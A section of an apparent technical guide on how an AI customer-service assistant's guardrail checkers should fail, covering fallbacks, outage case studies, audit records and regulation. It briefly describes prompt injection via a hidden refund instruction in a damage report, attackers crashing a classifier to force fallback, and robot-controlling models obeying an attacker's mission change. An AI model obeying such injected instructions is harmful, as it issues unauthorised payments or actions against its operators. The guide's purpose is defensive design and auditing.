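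A *circuit breaker* is software that stops calls to a failing service. While it is *closed*, calls go through and it counts failures. If, say, half of the last 20 calls fail, it becomes *open* and rejects further calls immediately. After a minute, it becomes *half-open* and lets one test call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes. Otherwise, it opens again for another minute. The names come from electrical switches, which carry no current when open. An open breaker can be combined with either a fail-open or a fail-closed policy.

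The breaker determines only whether to call the checker, so the system still needs a fallback for handling each message, or it will just fail sooner. While the breaker is open, the system should apply the fallback at once, record the check as skipped, and alert the staff.

Attackers may also be able to open the breaker. Someone who knows of an attachment that crashes the classifier could send ten copies within two seconds and switch every customer to the fallback. The retailer can prevent this by counting only failures on its own harmless test messages, unless the attachments bring down the whole classifier.

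### A simpler rule set

The chat software can store a short list of banned phrases and patterns and check messages against it without a network connection or a model. Suppose the list catches 60% of harmful messages and wrongly stops 1% of good ones, and that the other layers again stop half of the harmful messages that get through. The table adds this option to the earlier comparison for a 30-minute outage.

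| Share of messages that are harmful | Allow all | Use the rules | Block all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $521 | $250 | $4,162 |
| 1% | $5,208 | $2,125 | $4,125 |
| 5% | $26,042 | $10,456 | $3,958 |

Even mediocre rules cost less than allowing or blocking everything until about 1.9% of messages are harmful. These figures may overstate the rules' benefit, though. The crude messages that a phrase list catches are probably also the ones that the model would have declined, so the other layers may stop fewer than half of the messages that the list misses. The retailer can check this by running the rules on ordinary traffic every day and comparing their results with the classifier's, which also shows whether the rules still work.

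### What failed at Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Two large outages in 2025 began when components meant to check traffic stopped it. In Google's outage, the component was Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

In May 2025, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. No existing policy used the check, so its code never ran during the release. On 12 June, a policy update with blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed on the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. It returned no decisions, and callers received HTTP 503 (service unavailable).

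Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. But in some of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they depended on because they had no randomised backoff. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google promised to add the backoff, roll out policy data gradually, and isolate the checks so that they fail open. Failing open makes sense for quotas, since it usually lets some customers exceed their limits for a while. Failing open would be dangerous for authorisation, which Service Control also checks, and Google did not specify in its report which checks would fail open.

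Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program. The scoring model uses a set of traits, called *features*, listed in a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. On 18 November, a change to database permissions added duplicate features to the file, which pushed it over the limit.

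The result depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software a website used (Cloudflare, 2025). The new version crashed, and visitors received server errors. The old version produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, which looked like a real result although the model had not scored anything. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people.

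Most traffic recovered after about three hours, when engineers replaced the file with an earlier version. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded Cloudflare's control panel. Other Cloudflare services had failed differently. The company's login product, Access, blocked anyone it could not authenticate but did not interrupt existing sessions. The email filter lost one source of information and caught spam less accurately, but it kept delivering mail.

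*Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published a month later, states that the software should have used validated default settings when it could not read the file. If Bot Management still failed, the plan says, traffic should have continued with a "passable classification". The log would need to label that classification as a default so that nobody mistook it for a calculated score.

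In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its systems now "fail stale" where possible, meaning they reject an unreadable update and keep using the last configuration that worked. When there is no old configuration to use, engineers have chosen case by case whether to fail open or fail closed, and Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, so a bad file should affect only a small share of traffic before the system reverts it.

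The retailer could do the same with its harm classifier by testing each new version on 1,000 saved messages and keeping the old version if the test fails. But restoring an old configuration can bring back a mistake. If the retailer lowered its automatic refund limit from $500 to $100 because of fraud, restoring the old configuration would raise it to $500 again. The old version therefore needs an expiry date, and staff should be able to mark a version as unsafe to restore.

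A rollback should restore earlier settings but not earlier records of what has happened. *AuthGuard-R* makes this point about robots that act on signed permissions. If recovery from a crash restores an old copy of the list of used permissions, a robot may accept a permission that has already been used. A refund system restored from yesterday's backup could likewise repeat refunds it has paid since then.

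Fallbacks can also cause outages. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used an emergency switch to turn off some test rules. The switch had worked on other rules, but Cloudflare had never used it on this type. The software skipped the rule correctly, then crashed when it looked for the rule's results (Cloudflare, 2025). For about 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

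The November outage also locked many customers out of the control panel, because its login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. The retailer's staff should be able to change a fallback without going through the guardrail.

### Waiting, limiting and reviewing later

If no usable check is available, the retailer can still limit what the assistant does. In **read-only service**, the assistant answers questions and looks up the customer's own orders but cannot issue refunds or change an address. An instruction hidden in the courier's damage report then can't trigger a payment. Read-only service isn't enough if the assistant can look up other customers, because it could reveal one customer's address to another without changing any record.

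A **holding queue** suits refunds, about 417 of which arrive in half an hour. Suppose a short delay costs the retailer $0.50 per good refund (this figure is also invented).

| Share of refunds that are wrong | Pay all | Block all | Hold until the injection detector recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $208 | $2,062 | $206 |
| 10% | $2,083 | $1,875 | $188 |

Holding refunds costs about as much as paying them on an ordinary day and much less during an attack. These figures assume that the restored detector makes no mistakes. Once the detector is restored, a 30-minute backlog takes two and a half hours to clear if the detector can handle 20% more refunds than normally arrive. Releasing the whole queue at once could bring the detector down again.

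Chat customers will not wait that long, so a **fixed safe reply** is better for them. Staff write and approve it in advance, so it needs no check. It can give the helpline number and a link to the refund form.

**Release with later review** lets messages through and checks them afterwards. During Cloudflare's November outage, some websites bypassed its network and lost its filtering. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Aaron Turner of IANS Research said many of these sites should examine their firewall logs for that period.

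Reviewing messages after an outage can be poor value. If the restored classifier rechecked the 20,833 messages from the half-hour outage with its usual error rates, it would flag about 643, 19 of them harmful. Having people read all 643 would cost about $1,290, more than the $521 the harmful messages were expected to cost. Staff should read only the highest-scoring ones, unless finding a message early lets them prevent further harm.

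### Different fallbacks for different risks

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose choosing the fallback according to the action's risk. A checker called the Safety Oracle evaluates an AI system's proposed actions, and a separate enforcement layer decides what to do. If the Oracle takes too long, high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations, privileged tool use and physical movements with serious effects, stop and go into an audit queue with priority. Lower-risk actions may continue, but the system must log and escalate them. If the failures persist, a circuit breaker puts the system into a degraded mode so that a slow checker doesn't bring down everything that depends on it.

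Escalation here means that somebody examines the low-risk action after it has gone ahead. The retailer uses the same word for a different outcome and would call this release with later review.

Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the checker on 15 fixed cases in a simulated patient portal. The first version allowed 6 cases and escalated the other 9. After two updates, it allowed 9 and blocked 6. The demonstration tested whether the checker could be updated without changing the AI system it checks. It did not test safety or how the tiers perform in an outage, and Malomgré and Simoens do not claim production safety or clinical validity.

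The tiers depend on how much harm an action could do. They work well if stopping is harmless, but stopping can also do serious damage.

### Three cases where blocking is not safe

A delivery robot can usually just stop in an empty corridor, but it may do more harm by stopping in front of a fire exit or while lowering a load beside somebody. *AuthGuard-R* proves that, under its assumptions, its gate accepts only authorised actions. The proof does not ensure that the robot is in a safe position when the gate rejects its next action. The design includes a trusted emergency controller that the language model cannot control.

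Emergency actions need approval before the emergency, because the component that approves them may be what failed. An operator could write them into the signed mission, which can contain alternatives and conditions. For example, if the gate stops responding, the mission could allow the robot to finish lowering its load and move to a marked bay.

An attacker might want to make a robot stop or return to base, and one of the attacks in *AuthGuard-R* uses a false emergency to do this. The trigger for these defaults should therefore come from a trusted sensor or a lost connection to the gate, never from a sign or voice that the model has interpreted. In 240 preliminary trials, the language models followed an attacker's change of mission 109 times, and the gate rejected every resulting action. The trials did not include a full robot or simulator, so they can't show whether stopping was safe.

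Blocking everything after a checker fails can leave a transaction half finished. For example, the assistant might mark the kettle order as refunded, and a checker might then fail before the payment software sends the $40. If the system blocks every later step, the customer doesn't get the money, and a second request looks like a duplicate. Running every check before the first step avoids most such cases. Once the refund has begun, the system has to finish it or undo it.

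To finish the refund safely, the software must save a unique refund number before the payment starts. After a crash, it can check with the payment company whether a refund with that number has already gone through before sending anything again.

Google's UK outage shows how long recovery from an abrupt stop can take. Power returned to the computer halls after about 80 minutes, but many storage devices had shut down uncleanly and needed repair before service could resume. According to Google Cloud, most virtual machines came back more than three and a half hours after the power did.

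A customer writes that her son has just drunk kettle descaler. The harm classifier is down, so the assistant fails closed and replies, "Something went wrong. Please try again later." The average cost of $0.20 per stopped message doesn't show how serious a case like this is.

Failing open is also risky, because an unchecked model might tell her to do something dangerous. A fixed reply that tells her to call the emergency services or a poison helpline is safer than both. The retailer can include those numbers in every fallback reply, so no checker has to detect the emergency first. It can also use a local list of words such as "swallowed" and "overdose" to decide when to move the numbers to the top and alert a member of staff. The list can be broad, since a false match only shows an emergency number to somebody who doesn't need it.

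Malomgré and Simoens use a similar example, in which a patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply. If the checker is too uncertain, the system withholds the draft and puts the case in a priority audit queue. This protects the patient from bad advice but does nothing about the dizziness, so the hospital also needs to tell the patient how to get help and have a clinician answer by a set time.

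### The retailer's fallback table

The table below gives the retailer's choices. The time budget is three seconds each for messages and replies. Every fixed reply includes the helpline and emergency numbers. Reviewers could not handle all 20,000 refunds in a day-long outage, so only refunds above $200 go to them.

| Checker that failed | Item | First fallback | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
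| Any, after a bad update | All | Last known good configuration, up to seven days old | The row below for that checker |
| Personal-data detector | Customer's message | Replace every run of 13 or more digits, even with spaces or hyphens | Fixed reply with a link to a secure form, if the replacement also fails |
| Personal-data detector | Assistant's reply | Second copy of the detector on another server | Fixed reply with a link to the customer's own order page |
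| Harm classifier, for all messages | Message or reply | Second classifier | Simple rules, with later review of the highest scores; fixed reply if staff suspect an attack |
| Harm classifier, for one message only | Message or reply | One retry, then the second classifier | Fixed reply |
| Injection detector | Customer's message or attachment | One retry | Read-only service, with any refund held in the queue |
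| Injection detector | Refund not yet started | Hold and retry with backoff for up to 24 hours | Reviewer if above $200; otherwise block and explain how to ask again |
| Any | Refund already started | Finish or undo it under the same refund number | Reviewer |

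## Recording decisions for audit

The fallback table sets out what the retailer's guardrail should do. An auditor who wants to know what the guardrail did with a particular refund needs a *decision record*, the log entry for that refund. The record needs the fields that let the auditor answer six questions.

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the required checkers examine the item? | Item number, required checkers, status of each, how much text the system sent and how much the checker read |
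| Which versions ran? | Versions of the policy, checker, model and threshold |
| What did they find? | Category, score, position in the text |
| What did the system decide? | Outcome, and whether it came from a finding, a fallback or a reviewer |
| Did the system carry out the decision? | What the payment or chat software did, when, and its own transaction number |
| Did anyone override it? | Person, time, new outcome, reason |

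In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives a longer list of ten questions from what a reader may want to do with a record: explain a decision, know its limits, repeat it or challenge it. The retailer could usefully add two of them. An auditor may ask whether anyone can repeat the decision. A list of banned phrases gives the same answer every time, but a language-model detector may not, so the record should contain the model's settings or state that an exact repeat is impossible. A customer will ask how to challenge the decision, so the record should also name the form or desk that handles complaints.

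### Two blocked refunds

The records below are for two $40 refunds that the retailer blocked. The first customer's damage report contained a hidden instruction. The second customer attached a 200-page file, and the injection detector timed out on every attempt to read it.

| Field | First refund | Second refund |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Refund 1041, $40 | Refund 1977, $40 |
| Proposed | 3 March, 10:02 | 3 March, 10:05 |
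| Required checker | Injection detector, version 14 | Injection detector, version 14 |
| Status | Completed | Failed: timeout on all 11 attempts |
| Amount read | 10 of 10 pages | Unknown, out of 200 pages |
| Finding | Instruction to refund every order, page 7 | None |
| Policy version | Refunds 22 | Refunds 22 |
| Outcome | Block | Block |
| Basis for outcome | Finding | Fallback, after 24 hours |
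| Enforcement | Payment software sent nothing | Payment software sent nothing |
| Override | None | Employee 27 approved a new request, number 2210, on 5 March |

Both records have the same outcome, but staff can tell from the other fields that they need to look for an attacker in the first case and find out why the detector cannot handle long files in the second.

The second record is the last of three entries. The system wrote the first, with no outcome yet, when the refund joined the holding queue, and another when the 24 hours ran out. It wrote the last when the employee approved the refund. Adding entries instead of editing old ones preserves the information the system had at each point.

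### Five measures

With these fields, the retailer can calculate five measures. The examples are from one invented day of refunds.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items that every required checker read in full ÷ all items | 19,600 of 20,000, or 98% |
| Failure rate | Failed calls to a checker ÷ all calls to it | 900 of 20,500, or 4.4% |
| Outcome rate | Items with a given outcome ÷ all items | 2,000 of 20,000 escalated, or 10% |
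| Override rate | Outcomes a person changed ÷ outcomes a person re-examined | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Expired escalations | Escalations with no answer by the deadline ÷ all escalations | 200 of 2,000, or 10% |

Coverage and failure rate can change independently. In the example, 500 first calls failed, the system retried each once, and 400 of the retries failed too. The detector therefore failed 900 times but left only 400 refunds unchecked. By contrast, a classifier that cuts long texts to fit may have a failure rate of zero but poor coverage.

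The retailer should calculate the override rate as a share of the decisions that were re-examined, not of all 20,000 refunds. Otherwise, a team that never re-examined anything would have a perfect rate of zero. The retailer should also count blocks based on findings separately from blocks based on fallbacks, since releasing a refund after a timeout is no evidence that the detector was wrong.

### How a failing detector comes to look strict

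The earlier example of 400 failed checks logged as blocks covered a single day. Suppose instead that the injection detector gets slower over three weeks, while still flagging 0.5% of the refunds it finishes checking. The table gives daily figures for 20,000 refunds.

| Week | Timeouts | Refunds flagged | "Blocks" in the log | Flags ÷ completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 120 (0.6%) | 0.5% |
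| 2 | 400 | 98 | 498 (2.5%) | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 90 | 2,090 (10.5%) | 0.5% |

By the third week, the detector is catching fewer attacks, but its block rate has risen 17-fold. A manager comparing it with a rival product would conclude that it was far stricter. The detector would also appear to be wrong nearly every time if staff reviewed its blocks. If half of the flagged refunds and 99% of the timed-out ones were good, staff would release about 97% of the blocks.

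API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, a documentation page for the AISIX gateway, explains that when a check fails with an error and the gateway stops the item, the gateway's metrics still record the result as "blocked". A separate label, *error_type*, gives the cause and is "none" for ordinary policy matches. Operators who chart "blocked" without splitting it by *error_type* will see an outage as a rise in violations.

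### AARM's signed receipts

A log is poor evidence if the people under audit can edit it. Errico's AARM specification therefore requires a *tamper-evident receipt* for every action an agent attempts. The receipt contains the action and its parameters, the session's context, the identities involved, the decision with the matching policy and reason, any approval or deferral, and the result of carrying out the action. The system signs all of this with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature offline. The check fails if someone has changed the receipt after it was signed, for example by changing an amount from $40 to $400.

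A deferred action gets a receipt with the reason for the deferral. When the deferral is resolved or times out, the system must write a follow-up receipt with the final decision. An auditor can find unresolved deferrals by looking for deferral receipts with no follow-up.

The required fields don't include a check status. The retailer could record timeouts in the free-text reason field, but they would be hard to count there, so it should add a status field for each checker.

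Signatures also cannot reveal a missing receipt. If an employee deletes the receipt for a fraudulent refund, all the others remain valid. Errico recommends a *hash chain* for the log of session context. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so removing an entry breaks the chain. The retailer could chain its receipts too, but it would also need to regularly give an outsider a copy of the newest fingerprint, because deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still intact.

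A signed receipt can still be false. Brandes rewrote a sample record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed all four of the paper's automatic checks. Detecting a false record requires outside evidence, preferably from somebody the decision-maker does not control. For refunds, the payment company's statement provides that evidence. If it lists 17,510 payments and the retailer's log shows permission for only 17,500, ten payments bypassed the guardrail or lost their records.

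### Two telemetry traps

A common mistake in telemetry, the counts and timings engineers use to watch a running system, is to attribute a stop to the wrong component. When a guardrail in nr-llm blocks a reply, it raises an error. After Netresearch moved the guardrail to fix its cache leak, that error passed through the layer that counts model provider failures. Counting it as one would have been misleading, because the provider had answered normally. Netresearch now marks guardrail refusals so that telemetry records them as successful provider runs.

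At the retailer, the harm classifier stops 3% of replies. If telemetry counted these as provider failures, a provider that fails on 0.1% of calls would appear to fail on about 3.1%. Engineers might then switch to another provider, which would not help.

The second trap is unchecked traffic that the log doesn't identify as unchecked. API7 warns that AISIX does not screen its file routes, so text that a guardrail would block in a chat message passes if the user uploads it as a file. The usage record for the upload has empty guardrail fields and no marker for the missing check, even if the operator has set every guardrail to fail closed.

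AISIX records a reason when a guardrail fails open, but an empty reason does not prove that the check was complete. On some routes, the gateway replaces bytes it cannot decode, scans the rest and records no bypass. If two guardrails fail open on the same request, the record keeps only the first reason.

The retailer should therefore calculate coverage using a total from outside the guardrail, such as the web server's request count, and treat every request without a "completed" status as unchecked. If the web server received 1,000,000 messages and 5,000 uploads and the guardrail completed 1,000,000 checks, coverage is 99.5%, whereas using the total from the guardrail's own log would give 100%.

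### Evidence and privacy

An auditor usually needs the blocked text to judge whether the block was right. But a log that keeps every text would also hold the card numbers and addresses that the guardrail removed. NVIDIA tells developers to assume that others may be able to read the details attached to an outcome, and to leave out secrets, raw provider data and unnecessary user content.

According to API7, records from older AISIX gateways may contain content from users' requests, because operators' own checking scripts could write it into the reason field. Newer versions prevent this, but upgrading does not remove this content from old records, so API7 advises operators to keep access to those records restricted.

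The retailer could split the evidence between two data stores. One would hold the decision record, which contains the category, position, versions and outcome, and the retailer could keep it for years. The other would have fewer authorised readers and hold the text for perhaps 30 days, which is long enough for most complaints. Once the text is deleted, an auditor could still count decisions but could no longer re-judge them.

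If the retailer kept only the text of blocked messages, it would protect more customers' privacy but could never find its false negatives, which are all among the messages it allowed. In the earlier example, the harm classifier missed 100 harmful replies a day. A random sample of 1% of all replies would contain about one of them, along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Sampling more heavily from replies that scored just below the threshold would probably find more misses per stored text, but would overlook those the classifier scored very low.

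### The EU's test of a fixed vocabulary

The largest public collection of decision records comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). When a platform restricts a user's content or account, the law requires it to send that user a *statement of reasons*. Online platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November 2026, according to Brandes.

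Each statement has up to 35 fields. Many accept only values from a fixed list, including the fields for the type of restriction, the category of violation and the degree of automation. The European Commission's *API and Schema* page gives "DECISION_VISIBILITY_CONTENT_DISABLED" as an example of such a value. Other fields accept free text, including the facts behind the decision and the explanation of why the content broke the rule. The database records only restrictions, so nobody can use it to calculate coverage or how often a platform's checkers failed.

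*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compares them with the platforms' own transparency reports, which must now follow a common template. The two counts should in principle match. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

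| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

For YouTube's ads, the two counts differed by less than 2%, so close agreement is possible. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is right when the counts differ, or whether the difference comes from an error, a different way of counting or a different reading of the law.

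The fixed values were also less informative than they appear. Pinterest gave the content type of every statement as "other", nearly always with the label "Pin", which can mean an image, a video or something else. Most of Facebook's and Instagram's statements also used "other", to refer to accounts. The vocabulary partly explains this. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that the database has no field for showing that an action targets an account, so platforms have to use "other" and explain in free text.

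Some values contradicted other evidence. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it dated almost every one to the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Some statements also arrived late. The median delay was 30.9 days for X, 17.6 days for TikTok and close to zero for LinkedIn.

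A form can be complete and still lack the information it asks for. Brandes took a tiny sample, one statement from each of 25 platforms, graded the statements with a language model, and then checked the grades. Eighteen of them had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for facts. Another said it did not know the content's date and had copied the decision date so that the database would accept the statement.

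The retailer has an easier task than the Commission because one company writes all its records. It should still define each value with examples, track the share of records marked "other", and compare its totals with an independent count. If that share rises above a few percent, the list probably lacks a category that staff need.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisations using it monitor its operation. A high-risk system may well present such a risk while a required checker is down, so its log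 should show when that happened.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this resilience, but it does not make them compulsory or specify whether systems should fail open or closed.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Article 15 is in the same group of requirements and follows the same dates. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a retailer using a similar system to screen job applicants would need to comply.

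The definition of an adequate log is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. This is a reason to record what the reviewer of an escalated refund saw, as well as what they decided.

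### Testing the fallbacks and the log

The retailer can test its fallbacks by replacing the injection detector with a stand-in that fails on command, a technique called *fault injection*. For the test, the retailer shortens the 24-hour holding period to a minute. The table gives the expected results for a $40 refund with a ten-page damage report.

| Injected fault | Expected outcome | Expected record |
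|---|---|---|
| No reply | Hold, retry, then block | Failed: timeout; no finding; fallback |
| Reply with a missing bracket | Hold, retry, then block | Failed: malformed; no finding; fallback |
| Readable reply with the label "maybe" | Hold, retry, then block | Failed: unrecognised label; no finding; fallback |
| One page read, nothing found | Hold, retry, then block | Partial: 1 of 10 pages; fallback |
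| One page read, injection found | Block at once | Partial: 1 of 10 pages; finding on page 1 |
| Two failures, then a clean reply | Pay $40 once | Two failed attempts, one completed; no violation found |

Each test has to check both the outcome and the record. If a programmer's code turns every error into "injection found", the system correctly stops the refund but records a finding that no detector made. The record may also correctly show a block while the payment software pays the $40 anyway, so the tester should check the payment account too. In Errico's similar conformance tests, the tester submits a forbidden action, then confirms that it did not happen and that the system wrote a denial receipt.

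The retailer should run the tests with both good and bad refunds, because a system that blocks everything would pass most tests that use only bad ones. The last row of the table would expose such a system, because that refund is good and the retry succeeds.

API7's documentation suggests some less obvious cases. One is an audio transcript with invalid bytes, which the gateway can scan only in part. Another is a guardrail in "monitor" mode, which is supposed to observe without blocking. In AISIX, such a guardrail can still cause the gateway to refuse a request it cannot read, unless the operator has set the guardrail to fail open. A retailer testing a new rule in this mode could therefore block real customers' requests by accident.

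The software that validates the records needs its own test, because a record can have a valid structure and still lack content. Brandes took three sample records and made 164 copies, each with one deliberate fault. A standard structural check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, including 60 in which a field that answers one of the ten questions was empty. Brandes chose the faults, so these results don't predict how many errors such a check would catch in practice.

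The retailer's validator should therefore also reject empty answers and contradictions between fields. A failed check cannot have a finding, a block based on a finding must have one, and a blocked refund cannot have a payment number. Every injected test needs a marker in its record so that test failures don't count towards the real failure rate.
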